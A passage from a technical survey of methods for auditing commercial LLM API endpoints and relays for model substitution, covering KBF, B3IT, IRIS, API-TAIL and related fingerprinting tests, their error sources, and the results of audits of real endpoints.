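Mixed routing can defeat the basic version of the test. Suppose that a relay sends 10% of requests to a model that disagrees with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 40% of the probes. The expected number of mismatches is

224 × (0.9 × 0.013 + 0.1 × 0.40) ≈ 12

which passes. KBF has a separate procedure for this case. The auditor sends each batch twice and compares its share of mismatches with the official endpoint's on the same batch. Comparing like with like removes the variation between easy and hard batches. In simulations that replayed stored answers, this detected mixed routing 95% of the time once the relay diverted 15% to 34% of requests to a budget model. For substitutes in the same class as the claimed model, the relay had to divert 22% to 55%.

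The auditor can also estimate the diverted fraction from the same data. If a complete substitution would raise the mismatch rate by 40 percentage points and the auditor sees a rise of 8, the relay is probably diverting about 20% of requests. The estimate requires knowing the substitute model, and it applies only to the audited requests, because a relay that recognises the probes could treat them differently from ordinary traffic.

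They are harder to recognise than a published list of questions, because the auditor can generate new facts or reword old ones. Each of four other formats, including questions about names and single questions with free-text answers, detected all ten substitutions tested and raised no false alarms in five controls.

### Prompts on the border between two answers

KBF probes rely on stable answers, but unstable answers can be more useful for detecting change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses border inputs, which are prompts where two or more tokens tie as the most likely. A tiny change in the weights is likely to break the tie. The paper's method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), needs only the first token of each answer. Chauvin also led the work on log-probability tracking, and B3IT extends the idea to the many endpoints that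 don't return log-probabilities.

#### Why low temperature magnifies small changes

Suppose that two tokens have the highest logits and the rest are far behind. If the gap between the two is g, the softmax function gives the leading token the probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−g / T))

where T is the temperature. Now suppose that a small change in the weights increases the gap by 0.01. The table compares its effect on a border input, where the gap was 0, and on an ordinary prompt, where it was 1.

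| Temperature | Border input, before → after | Ordinary prompt, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.2% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

At a temperature of 1, the change barely affects the output for either prompt. At low temperatures, the ordinary prompt always returns the same token, before and after the change. The border input returns two tokens about equally often before the change, and almost always returns the same one after it.

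The ease of detecting a change depends on how much it shifts the probability compared with the random variation in the answers. For a small shift Δ in the gap, the square of this signal-to-noise ratio is approximately

SNR² ≈ p(1 − p) × Δ² / T²

per answer. For a border input, p(1 − p) stays at ¼, so the ratio grows without limit as T approaches zero. For an ordinary prompt, p(1 − p) shrinks exponentially, much faster than T², so the ratio goes to zero. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.01 makes the squared ratio 10,000 times larger for a border input, and the number of answers needed falls by roughly the same factor. Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result, which holds for almost any direction in which the weights might change.

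Exact ties between logits occur partly because computers round them; they would almost never tie if they could take any value. In the BF16 format, for example, numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, so the two highest logits can easily round to the same value. Small variations in the arithmetic between requests then help determine which token is chosen.

#### Finding border inputs with three samples

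B3IT sends very short random prompts at a temperature of 0, three times each, and keeps any prompt that gets more than one distinct answer. The auditor doesn't need to see logits to do this.

Taking three samples per candidate is a compromise between detecting border inputs and wasting requests on other candidates, which are the majority. If two tokens are equally likely, two samples differ 50% of the time, three include both tokens 75% of the time and four do so 87.5% of the time. If a fraction f of candidates are border inputs and sampling stops when the answers differ, finding one takes an average of 4/f requests with up to two samples per candidate and 4/f − 2/3 with up to three. Four samples are better than three only if more than three quarters of candidates are border inputs. If 2% are, the averages are 200 requests with two samples, about 199 with three and about 227 with four.

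Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 endpoints, which covered 78 models and 34 providers. They tried 1,000 candidate prompts on each endpoint and found at least one border input on 73% of them. Doubling the number of prompts and allowing some models to reason first raised this to 78%. They chose relatively cheap endpoints, so the share could differ for expensive models. The method failed completely on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the caller can't see the first token the model generates.

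Border inputs often differ between endpoints, even when both honestly serve the same weights. A border input on one endpoint had 2.4 times the odds of being one on another provider's endpoint for the same model, and only 1.07 times the odds for a different model. B3IT is therefore suited to tracking one endpoint over time, not to checking whether it serves the claimed model.

#### Deciding whether the endpoint has changed

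The simplest decision rule is to report a change if a token appears in one set of answers but not the other. With too few samples, this rule raises false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, three new answers will all be the same a quarter of the time, and the rule will wrongly report a change. With five border inputs, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 76%.

In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a more gradual measure. They collected 50 reference answers and three new answers for each of five border inputs, and calculated the total variation distance for each:

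TV = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of answer i in the two sets. They then averaged over the five prompts. If the reference is split evenly between two tokens, three identical answers give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives 0.17. On an unchanged endpoint with even ties, all five prompts would have to return three identical answers for the average to reach 0.5, which happens about once in 1,000 checks. If the ties break, the average reaches 0.5 every time.

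The team tested B3IT on nine open-weight models, altered in the same ways as in the tests of log-probability tracking. B3IT reached an AUROC of 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 a year, assuming hourly monitoring at GPT-4.1's prices. At the same cost, the best text-only alternative, a version of Model Equality Testing at a temperature of 0, reached 0.61. Reaching 0.88 with that method would cost $67 a year. B3IT could often detect even a single step of further training, with an AUROC of 0.87.

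Log-probability tracking is even cheaper where an API supports it. The comparison with Model Equality Testing is somewhat unfair, because that test was designed to audit ordinary tasks, on which a tiny change in the weights may not matter to the user.

The team ran B3IT daily for 23 days on 53 live endpoints from an earlier list, and counted a change only if the distance stayed above 0.5 for at least four days. They found eight changes. Requiring a change to persist reduces false alarms, but the method can then miss a provider that switches models for a day.

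Chauvin's *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* includes a plot of 93 endpoints in which the search for border inputs approaches a limit as the temperature falls towards zero, but the results at exactly zero differ from that limit. The difference remains unexplained, though providers may have special code for a temperature of zero. If so, an auditor who tests only at zero could miss a change that affects customers who use other temperatures.

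### Comparing queries, cost and access

| Test | Question it answers | Requests per check | Reported cost | Reference the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Same distribution of text? | 250 | Under $1 per audit | Completions from a trusted copy, or from an earlier date |
| KBF | Same recalled facts? | At least 23 for 224 probes | Up to $0.24 for the first 16 models, $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra | Official API |
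| B3IT | Any change since last time? | 15 | About $0.0003 at GPT-4.1's prices | Earlier answers from the same endpoint |
| Rank-based test | Same distribution of text? | One per prompt | Not comparable, since most of the work is local | The model's weights |
| Energy-distance fingerprint | Any change since last time? | 800 | Not reported | Earlier answers from the same endpoint |
| October 2026 relay test | Same choices from short lists? | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 | Official API or a trusted copy |

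These costs exclude most of the preparation. Generating 3,696 KBF probes for six flagship models cost $7.07, and the auditor can reuse them until the developer releases a new version. For B3IT, finding the border inputs and collecting the reference answers cost less than half a cent per endpoint.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that runs mostly on the auditor's own machine. The auditor sends each prompt to the endpoint once and generates many answers to it with a local copy of the claimed model. Every answer is scored by how unexpected its tokens are to the local model. If the endpoint's answer is more unexpected than 93 of 100 local ones, its rank is 0.93. An honest endpoint's ranks should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the test rejects the endpoint if they aren't. The prompts can be ordinary user requests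 that never repeat, so a provider has little chance of recognising them, but the auditor needs the claimed model's weights.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of repeated testing with a system that accumulates evidence over successive checks and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold. The system converts the first token of each answer into a list of numbers and calculates an energy distance, which has the same structure as the MMD but measures how far apart answers are instead of how alike they are. In tests on a local server, it detected changes of model, quantization and serving software at the next check, but took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. It uses the same prompts for every endpoint, so the auditor doesn't have to search for new ones after a change,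 which B3IT may require.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026) describes a test that asks an endpoint five questions, 50 times each, with a fixed list of possible answers for each question. A chi-squared test compares the answer counts for each question with 1,000 stored reference answers. A formula then combines the five p-values so that strong evidence from one question still counts when the other four show no difference. For example, four p-values of 0.5 and one of 0.0001 combine to about 0.0005. In tests with four claimed models, the decision was correct more than 99.5% of the time, but harmless changes to an endpoint's settings could cause a rejection.

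The rank-based test and *API-TAIL* both need the model's weights, so a buyer of a proprietary model has to choose between KBF, the relay test, and running Model Equality Testing against the official API. A buyer of an open-weight model can also use the rank-based test or *API-TAIL*. *API-TAIL* detected relays that diverted only 10% of requests after a few hundred requests, and it met its false-alarm criterion on all 26 ordinary honest endpoints tested.

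An auditor can also combine tests. B3IT is cheap enough to run every hour, but its alarm shows only that something has changed. The auditor can then spend a few cents on KBF to check whether the endpoint still answers like the official model.

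## How prompt-and-completion tests go wrong

A test that compares answers can wrongly flag an honest provider or miss a dishonest one. Most false positives come from settings that change a model's answers without changing the model. Misses are most likely when a relay sends only some requests to another model, when the provider prepares for the test, or when the substitute is closely related to the advertised model.

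### Honest endpoints that look dishonest

A relay may add a role prompt, use another temperature or insert retrieved documents, and each of these changes the answers. Fang and colleagues measured how often such changes cause false alarms in their own method, KBF, and in four others: Model Equality Testing, LLMmap, ZeroPrint and IRIS. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ZeroPrint, which changes a few words in a prompt and measures how the answer shifts. IRIS, by Zhang and colleagues, prompts the model for random numbers and strings.

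The team set up five models in six configurations. One configuration had a temperature of 0 and no role prompt. The other five had role prompts, such as customer support or academic writing, and temperatures from 0 to 0.7. Two of these also added retrieved text. The endpoint served the claimed model in 30 trials, so any alarm in those trials was false, and it served a substitute in 60 trials. The table also shows a separate retest of 16 models without these changes.

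| Method | False alarms, ordinary retest | False alarms, six configurations | Substitutions detected, six configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 1 of 16 | 29 of 30 | 60 of 60 |
| ZeroPrint | 1 of 16 | 23 of 30 | 45 of 60 |
| LLMmap | 5 of 16 | 19 of 30 | 46 of 60 |
| IRIS | 4 of 16 | 6 of 30 | 48 of 60 |
| KBF | 0 of 16 | 0 of 30 | 60 of 60 |

Model Equality Testing rejected 89 of the 90 endpoints, so its perfect detection rate means little here. The test still worked as intended, because it checks whether two endpoints produce the same distribution of text, and a new temperature or role prompt changes that distribution. Even without a role prompt, it raised false alarms in four of five trials, probably because it compared answers at temperature 0 with reference answers generated at a higher one.

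LLMmap's errors depend less on settings. It wrongly flagged three of the five models in the plainest configuration and three or four in each of the others. An endpoint passes only if the claimed model is the closest stored model, so a similar model in the stored set is enough to cause a false alarm.

Fang and colleagues ran this comparison themselves and had to adapt the other methods. For instance, they replaced ZeroPrint's threshold because its developers had chosen it to test whether one model derives from another. The 30 trials also reuse five models, so they aren't independent. IRIS's developers measured a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, compared with 4 in 16 in the ordinary retest. But their figure applies to honest answers that resemble the calibration data, and answers from another day or host may not resemble it.

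KBF does well partly because it discards any fact on which the official model changes its answer when the settings change, but it can still fail. A system prompt asking for approximate answers raised Kimi-K2's mismatches to 20.0%, enough for a false rejection. GPT-4.1-nano, for which KBF had only 109 probes, failed at a temperature of 1. In a larger test of 16 models under five configurations, KBF produced 2 false alarms in 80 trials, both for GLM-4.7-Flash, which had given inconsistent answers on 16.2% of its probes during calibration.

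With this tolerance, KBF flagged none of nine hosts that served quantized copies of GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2. A more sensitive test, which compares the endpoints probe by probe instead of comparing total mismatches, separated four of the nine from the reference. A buyer who paid for full precision would prefer the more sensitive test, unlike one who is happy with 8-bit or 4-bit weights.

A test can also go wrong because an honest developer has updated its model. All 16 of KBF's original probe sets remained valid for seven weeks. By September 10, 2026, about six months after enrolment, GLM-5's rate of disagreement with its old answers had risen from 4.2% to 16.5%, while the other ten endpoints tested that day were still consistent with theirs. An auditor relying on the March answers could have blamed a relay for a change at the official endpoint. Querying the official endpoint again on the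 day of the audit avoids this mistake.

Reference calls may not run with the settings the auditor requested. When Wu and colleagues tried to turn off reasoning in their official reference calls, Anthropic's Opus model returned a block of reasoning anyway, and OpenAI's Astra model rejected the setting. Some hosts also ignore the requested temperature. *API-TAIL* checked for this by sending 20 prompts at temperatures of 0 and 1 and comparing the first 16 tokens of the answers.

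An auditor who can't find out the settings can choose probes that the settings hardly affect, as KBF does, or compare the endpoint with a range of configurations an honest provider might use. AdaptPrint instead builds its questions from the service's own answers.

### Traces of the serving software and hardware

Even with identical weights and settings, a model's answers can depend on the inference engine, the program that runs the model and schedules its requests. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026), as summarised by *API-TAIL*, isolated this effect by running five open-weight models on five engines while holding the rest of the setup fixed.

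The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 after each addition. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A language model does billions of additions, and engines and graphics cards do them in different orders.

Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, give an example in which this changes the answer. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup:

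| Engine | Attention software | Graphics card | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGLang | FlashAttention | A100 | 37.8% | 62.2% |
| SGLang | FlashInfer | H100 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| TensorRT-LLM | FlashInfer | H100 | 56.2% | 43.8% |

At temperature 0, the setup in the top row returns "No" and the setup in the bottom row returns "Yes", although both run the same model.

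The team used this effect to identify the serving system from text alone. They built 30 combinations of four engines, six attention routines and three graphics cards, and sent each combination prompts sensitive to rounding. Some were yes/no questions like the one above, and others asked the model to find a string in a long text or repeat a sentence 100 times. A classifier then learned which answers went with which component. At temperatures above 0, it took a majority vote over 50 repetitions.

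| Component | Random guessing | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 25% | 100% | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Attention software | 17% | 100% | 71% | 58% | 46% |
| Graphics card | 33% | 100% | 78% | 59% | 58% |

At a temperature of 0, as few as 113 prompts were enough for a perfect score. But the conditions favoured the classifier, because Wimbauer and colleagues knew the model and its system prompt and could build a reference system for every combination. When trained at one temperature and tested at another, the classifier identified the graphics card only 34% to 42% of the time, close to guessing. The method would probably not work on the private systems of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because outsiders can't build the reference system. An operator who wants to hide its setup can limit the number of prompts per customer, or add noise, which makes answers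 less consistent.

Differences between serving systems cause false alarms in tests meant to check the model, though a customer could use the same tests to check whether a host runs the hardware it promised. Zhang and colleagues used IRIS to compare hosts that sold the same open-weight model through OpenRouter, and it told 14 of 15 pairs of hosts apart. They attribute the differences to quantization and low-level software. If an auditor had taken one host in any of those 14 pairs as the reference, the other would have appeared to serve a different model.

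To avoid false accusations, an auditor can measure several trusted hosts and flag an endpoint only if it differs from them by more than they differ from each other.

### Why averages hide mixed routing

A test that averages over all answers can miss a relay that sends only 10% of requests to a cheaper model, because the other 90% of the answers are genuine. Suppose the test scores each answer by how much it differs from the claimed model's usual answers. Genuine answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the substitute's answers average 2. If the relay diverts every request, the average score is 2, which is obvious after a few answers. If it diverts 10%, the average is 0.2, which random variation in a small sample can easily hide.

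A better approach is to look for single answers that the genuine model would almost never give, which Zhang and colleagues call tells. Suppose the substitute gives a tell half the time. If the relay diverts a fraction ε of requests, the chance of seeing at least one tell in m requests is

1 − (1 − ε × 0.5)^m

This table shows how many requests each approach needs in the example to catch the relay 95% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%:

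| Requests diverted | Using the average score | Looking for one tell |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 90 | 29 |
| 10% | about 320 | 59 |
| 5% | about 1,180 | 119 |

Halving the share of requests diverted to another model roughly quadruples the number of requests needed to detect it by comparing averages, but only doubles the number needed when looking for tells, the answers that give away the other model. Looking for tells works only if the genuine model almost never gives such answers. To keep false alarms below 5% over 119 requests, the genuine model can give one no more than about once in 2,400 answers, and closely related models rarely differ that cleanly.

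Separate requests test a relay better than one long answer does, because the relay chooses a model once per request. An answer containing 300 random numbers reveals only one routing decision.

#### IRIS

IRIS prompts an endpoint for short random outputs, such as coin flips or strings of digits, and a classifier estimates how likely each answer is to have come from the claimed model. IRIS averages these scores to check for complete substitution and counts the answers whose score passes a threshold to check for mixed routing. Before contacting the suspect endpoint, it uses a small trial on known models to work out how many requests it needs.

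As with KBF, the auditor can also use the results to estimate the diverted share:

ε ≈ (f − a) / (q − a)

The share of requests that a relay diverts to a substitute model is about (f − a) / (q − a), where f is the share of tells (answers more typical of the substitute) in the audit, a is the share that the genuine model gives, and q is the share that the substitute gives. In an invented audit of 80 requests, 18 answers (22.5%) are tells. If the genuine model gives tells 5% of the time and the substitute 65%, the relay is diverting about (0.225 − 0.05) / (0.65 − 0.05) ≈ 29% of requests. If the substitute is unknown, the auditor can set q to 1 and get a lower bound, in this case 18%.

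Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on 17 commercial and open models, mixing real answers from two models to imitate a dishonest relay. With 30% of requests diverted to a substitute model and 80 requests per audit, IRIS caught the relay 85% of the time on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. When they removed the substitute from the list of known models, it still caught the relay 78% of the time.

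The 85% average covers only the 218 of 272 model pairs whose answers differed enough. The 54 excluded pairs include close relatives, such as models within the Qwen3 and GPT-4 families. If IRIS almost never caught substitution in the excluded pairs, its average over all 272 would be about 68%. That lower figure may be more realistic for a buyer worried about swaps within a family.

#### API-TAIL

*API-TAIL* (October 2026) looks for odd answers in ordinary text. It starts from the observation that an honest provider's settings shift all the answers together, whereas a substitute produces individual answers that remain odd under any setting. It has three steps:

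1. **Score each answer.** The auditor runs the claimed model locally and computes the surprisal of every returned token, which is high when the model gave that token a low probability. The score is z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²), where sₜ is the surprisal of token t, Hₜ is the surprisal the model expects at that point and σₜ² is its variance. An answer with a total surprisal of 60, where the model expects 40 with a standard deviation of 5, scores 4.
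2. **Remove the common shift.** The auditor finds the temperature between 0.3 and 1.8 at which the scores of the whole batch add up to about zero. If the provider runs the model hotter than expected, this step absorbs the difference.
3. **Count the outliers.** The auditor counts the answers that still score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are too many.

If scores for answers from the claimed model followed a normal distribution, only about one answer in 740 would score above 3. Real settings are less predictable, so the team generated answers from that model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations and based the limit on the one with the most outliers. The limit was five to eight outliers in a batch of 200, depending on the model and answer length.

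The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the choice of configurations. When the team left out those that penalise repetition, the rate for short answers from the Qwen developer's own endpoint rose to 26.9%. With them included, the highest rate on any of the 26 ordinary honest endpoints was 6.9%, below the team's limit of 10%.

The table shows how often the method caught a relay that diverted 10% of requests:

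| Claimed model | Substitute | Longest answer | 200 requests | 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 30 tokens | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, independent host | 30 tokens | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, independent host | 400 tokens | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 400 tokens | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 30 tokens | 89% | 100% |

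The method caught at least 69% of such relays in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute and answer length. The main exception was the previous Qwen release on the developer's own platform. With long answers, the method caught that substitute at most 7% of the time, even when the relay diverted a quarter of the requests.

The team tested two other kinds of endpoint separately. One provider that documents adding its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. Endpoints with 4-bit weights nearly always passed with short answers, but some serving Gemma failed more than a third of audits with long ones.

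The team also gave Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test thresholds wide enough to accept the same honest configurations. With 200 requests and 10% of them diverted, neither test detected anything. Model Equality Testing had rejected nearly every honest endpoint with changed settings in the KBF comparison, but once it tolerated those settings, it missed mixed routing. The team adapted both tests itself, so the exact figures may understate how well they perform. An audit took less than $0.16 in API charges and two to eight minutes on a graphics card.

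#### What these tests miss

Buyers of proprietary models, who don't have the weights, can use KBF's procedure for mixed routing, but reliable detection requires the relay to divert a larger share of requests. In the hardest of the eight pairs that Fang and colleagues tested, a relay claims to sell Claude Sonnet 4.6 but diverts requests to GLM-5. Sending the questions a second time lowers the share needed for 95% detection from 75% to 55%.

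Weak substitutes are easier to catch. In their study of relays, Wu and colleagues simulated substitution with a Haiku model and a GLM model. Their test flagged every mixture in which one of these models supplied at least 25% of the answers, and it flagged no comparisons between two sets of official answers.

The detection rates for IRIS, KBF and API-TAIL come mainly from simulations that randomly choose which requests go to the substitute model. A real relay could route requests by prompt topic, customer account or time of day. An audit is more representative if it runs over several days and uses prompts like the customer's normal traffic.

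### Providers that prepare for the test

A provider can recognise probes and treat them differently from ordinary requests, or adapt a weaker model to pass the test. Zhang and colleagues cite 2026 work by Jiahao Zhang, Xiuyu Li and Suhang Wang showing that a weaker model can be adapted to pass fingerprinting audits. A pass is therefore weaker evidence than it appears to be in experiments in which no provider tries to cheat.

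Fang and colleagues did test one crude form of deception, by telling 15 models in the system prompt that they were Claude Opus 4.6. The false name alone didn't disturb the fingerprint, as each model's answers to the KBF probes stayed consistent with its earlier ones. The experiment doesn't show how KBF would fare against a model adapted to pass the test, and Fang and colleagues say that the method offers no security against a relay that recognises every probe.

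An auditor has several ways to make cheating harder:

- **Keep the probes private and renew them.** The auditor's own questions are safer than a published list, but only until the relay has seen them. KBF's facts are cheap to replace or reword.
- **Make them look ordinary.** Like the rank-based test, *API-TAIL* can use ordinary requests. Its prompts were real user conversations, code and mathematics in English and Chinese.
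- **Use harder tests.** Difficult tasks on which the claimed model clearly beats cheaper ones measure what the customer is paying for. A substitute that passes them is likely to cost the provider more to run, which reduces the reason to cheat.

Hard tasks measure ability, so a different model of equal strength could pass them. An auditor who needs to identify the exact model also needs probes that distinguish models of similar ability.

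Text alone may not be enough to identify a model when the stakes are high. Cai and colleagues regard low rates of model substitution as a reason to fall back on trusted hardware, which can prove what software it runs. This requires the provider to cooperate, and a relay that secretly substitutes models is unlikely to do so.

### Close relatives and derived models

The accuracy of answer-based tests drops sharply when the question is whether one model derives from another. In their *SoK* survey, Shao and colleagues built a benchmark for this question called LeaFBench. It contains 149 model instances derived from seven base models by further training, quantization, merging and other changes, including changes to the system prompt and sampling settings.

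The four methods that use only a model's answers reached AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.71, while HuRef and PDF, which compare the weights directly, exceeded 0.99. At a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models as derived, Model Equality Testing detected 36% of the derived models, LLMmap 25% and TRAP 23%.

These results are weaker than plain accuracy suggests. LLMmap's accuracy was 84%, but a test that always answered "unrelated" would be right roughly 85% of the time, because with seven base models only about one pair in seven can be related.

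The table shows the AUROC for different ways of making the derived model:

| Change to the model | LLMmap | Model Equality Testing | TRAP | HuRef (needs the weights) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction training | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| General further training | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Light further training | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 1.00 |
| Quantization | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
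| Merging with another model | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Distillation into a smaller model | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 1.00 |

Changes that don't alter the model's weights, such as a role prompt, retrieved documents or a different sampling strategy, lowered scores less. With these changes, the same three answer-based methods scored between 0.65 and 0.77.

Model Equality Testing scores near 0.5 on LeaFBench, which measures whether a method can still match a model to its ancestor after further training. A test that detects the further training therefore gets a low score. Gao and colleagues designed Model Equality Testing to detect such changes and counted the same sensitivity as a success.

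Model Equality Testing also scored higher when the source model had instruction training (0.69 to 0.83) than when it was a base model that only continues text (0.44 to 0.66). Shao and colleagues suggest that base models give more random and varied answers, which leaves less of a pattern to match.

Newer methods have improved on these results only slightly. ZeroPrint scored 0.720 on LeaFBench with 200 queries per model, and 0.778 with about three times as many. Its fingerprints stayed similar when the prompts were paraphrased or noise was added to the output. But at a 1% false-accusation rate, it found only 37% of the derived models.

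Customers will find it hard to tell two versions of the same model apart. In the random-sequence tests by Richardeau and colleagues, the classifier recognised models with one harmful system prompt 86.2% of the time, but only 57.3% and 55.0% with two other prompts. Recognition also fell at higher temperatures. Without a system prompt, it dropped from 97.7% of instances at a temperature of 0.4 to 71.5% at 1.0.

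Sending more requests helps tell closely related models apart, as the Qwen3.6-27B results show, but only when their answers differ under the provider's settings. Otherwise, an auditor can report that the answers fit both versions and compare the log-probabilities if the endpoint returns them.

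## Audits of real endpoints and what their results can prove

Researchers who build their own test endpoints know which model is behind each one. When they audit commercial endpoints, usually only the provider knows, so they have to infer the cause of any difference they find. In six audits, the flagged share ranged from 4% to 46%:

| Audit | Date | What it covered | Test | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
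| Gao and colleagues | Summer 2024 | 31 endpoints for four Llama models | Does the text differ from that of Meta's weights? | 11 (35%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | September to December 2025 | 24 endpoints from three shadow APIs | Is the closest known model the advertised one? | 11 (46%) |
| Fang and colleagues | 2026 | 28 endpoints on six relay platforms | Do the recalled facts match the official API's? | 7 (25%) |
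| Bruckner | July 2026 | 34 pairs of hosts selling the same model | Are the two hosts' one-word answers unusually far apart? | 10 (29%) |
| Parikh | October 2026 | 96 endpoints for 13 open-weight models | Is the closest known model the advertised one? | 4 (4%) |
| Wu and colleagues | Published November 2026 | 20 relays selling GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 | Is accuracy different from the official API's? | 9 relays (45%) |

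None of these figures estimates how common substitution is across the market.

### Why the rates differ

Much of the variation comes from what each test measures. When Parikh matched each endpoint's answers to the most likely of 94 models, four endpoints matched a model other than the advertised one. Comparing the same answers with those from other hosts of the same model flagged 22 endpoints (23%), including those four. The other 18 were still closest to the advertised model but behaved differently from their peers. Reasoning settings explain part of this difference. DeepSeek V4 Flash reasoned on at least 99% of calls at 11 of its 15 endpoints and on none at three others.

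Gao and colleagues tested only whether an endpoint's completions differed from those of Meta's weights. Perplexity and Amazon accounted for seven of the 11 endpoints they flagged. Completions from Perplexity's Llama-3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did, but that doesn't show that Perplexity had swapped the model. Its completions seemed to vary less than those from Meta's weights, which a lower temperature could also cause. Every endpoint from Anyscale, Azure, Deepinfra and Together.ai passed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together.ai, which the paper discloses.

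The studies also looked at different markets. Parikh tested named hosts of open-weight models, which compete on a platform where customers can compare them. The shadow API study looked at a much less accountable market. Zhang and colleagues found 17 services in the code of 187 research papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed venues. Individuals without verifiable identities run 15 of the services, and four services had closed by the time of writing. The study tested only three in depth, chosen partly for their popularity, so its 46% figure doesn't describe the other 14.

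The results also varied by advertised model. Six of the seven endpoints that Fang and colleagues flagged were advertised as serving Claude models, the most expensive in the test. They flagged none advertised as serving GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 or Gemini 3 Flash.

The evidence on price is mixed. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and Fang and colleagues flagged the low-priced version on five of them and the higher-priced version on only one. This comparison holds the platform and the advertised model constant. Wu and colleagues flagged seven of ten low-price relays and two of ten others, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and loss of accuracy, but they had only 24 endpoints.

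The number of endpoints flagged also depends on the threshold. Bruckner flagged a pair of hosts if their distance exceeded the 5th percentile of distances between different models, but overstates the result by describing such pairs as differing more than two distinct models typically do. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 on Azure and on OpenAI's API were 0.392 apart, less than the typical 0.463 between different models. The difference was larger for Llama 3.2 3B, where Cloudflare and Parasail were 0.716 apart. Two of the seven endpoints that Fang and colleagues flagged were also close to the threshold.

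#### False matches in the shadow API study

Zhang and colleagues relied on LLMmap for their main result. In four of the 11 mismatches, it matched the endpoint to a different developer's model: two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, one sold as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, and one sold as DeepSeek-Chat matched Gemma 2 9B. The other seven matched a different model from the same developer, and such models are easier to confuse with each other.

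LLMmap's false-alarm rate was 3% in the team's controlled test, but it wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints (31%) when Fang and colleagues tested it. If all 24 endpoints were honest, the first rate would produce about one false alarm and the second about seven. Some of the 11 mismatches are probably real, but the 46% mismatch rate is uncertain.

This uncertainty applies to the two GPT-5 endpoints, whose accuracy on a mathematics competition was only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official API's. Zhang and colleagues would expect a much larger gap from a model with 9 billion parameters. LLMmap may have been wrong, or the relays may have sent different requests to different models. The evidence against the GPT-4o-mini endpoint is stronger, because its mathematics score also fell sharply and its answers differed from the official ones in a separate statistical test.

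A matching fingerprint can also mislead. The Gemini-2.5-flash endpoints of all three shadow APIs matched the right model, yet their accuracy on medical questions fell by about 47 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the providers ran the genuine model with little or no reasoning to save money.

#### Results change within weeks

Wu and colleagues repeated their audit 11 to 18 days later on 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model. Seven gained or lost a flag, or six when the researchers applied the same statistical correction to both rounds.

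One relay's GPT-6 Astra endpoint scored slightly above the official API in the first round and about 25 points below it in the second. When later asked about the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature, it sometimes answered correctly and sometimes replied that the prize had not yet been awarded. This is consistent with the relay sending some of its traffic to an older model. But the team did not run a dedicated retest of the official API against itself, so nobody knows how many flags would change by chance.

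### The order of work

An auditor can avoid many of these problems by making decisions in this order:

1. **State the claim.** Write down the model, version, number format and reasoning setting that the provider advertises, and which differences count as honest service.
2. **Fix the reference.** Use the developer's API, a local copy or several trusted hosts, and collect fresh answers for each audit. Parikh's stored profiles came from whichever host OpenRouter chose, and about 17% of the Mistral Small 3.2 profile came from the endpoint that later failed. Parikh rebuilt the profiles from specific hosts, and all four mismatches remained.
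3. **Pin the provider.** Turn off fallbacks and record the provider and model name in every response.
4. **Match the settings.** Parikh found that a Kimi K2.5 endpoint answered like the older Kimi K2. Three other Kimi K2.5 hosts did the same when Parikh turned off reasoning, so the mismatch probably reflects a setting.
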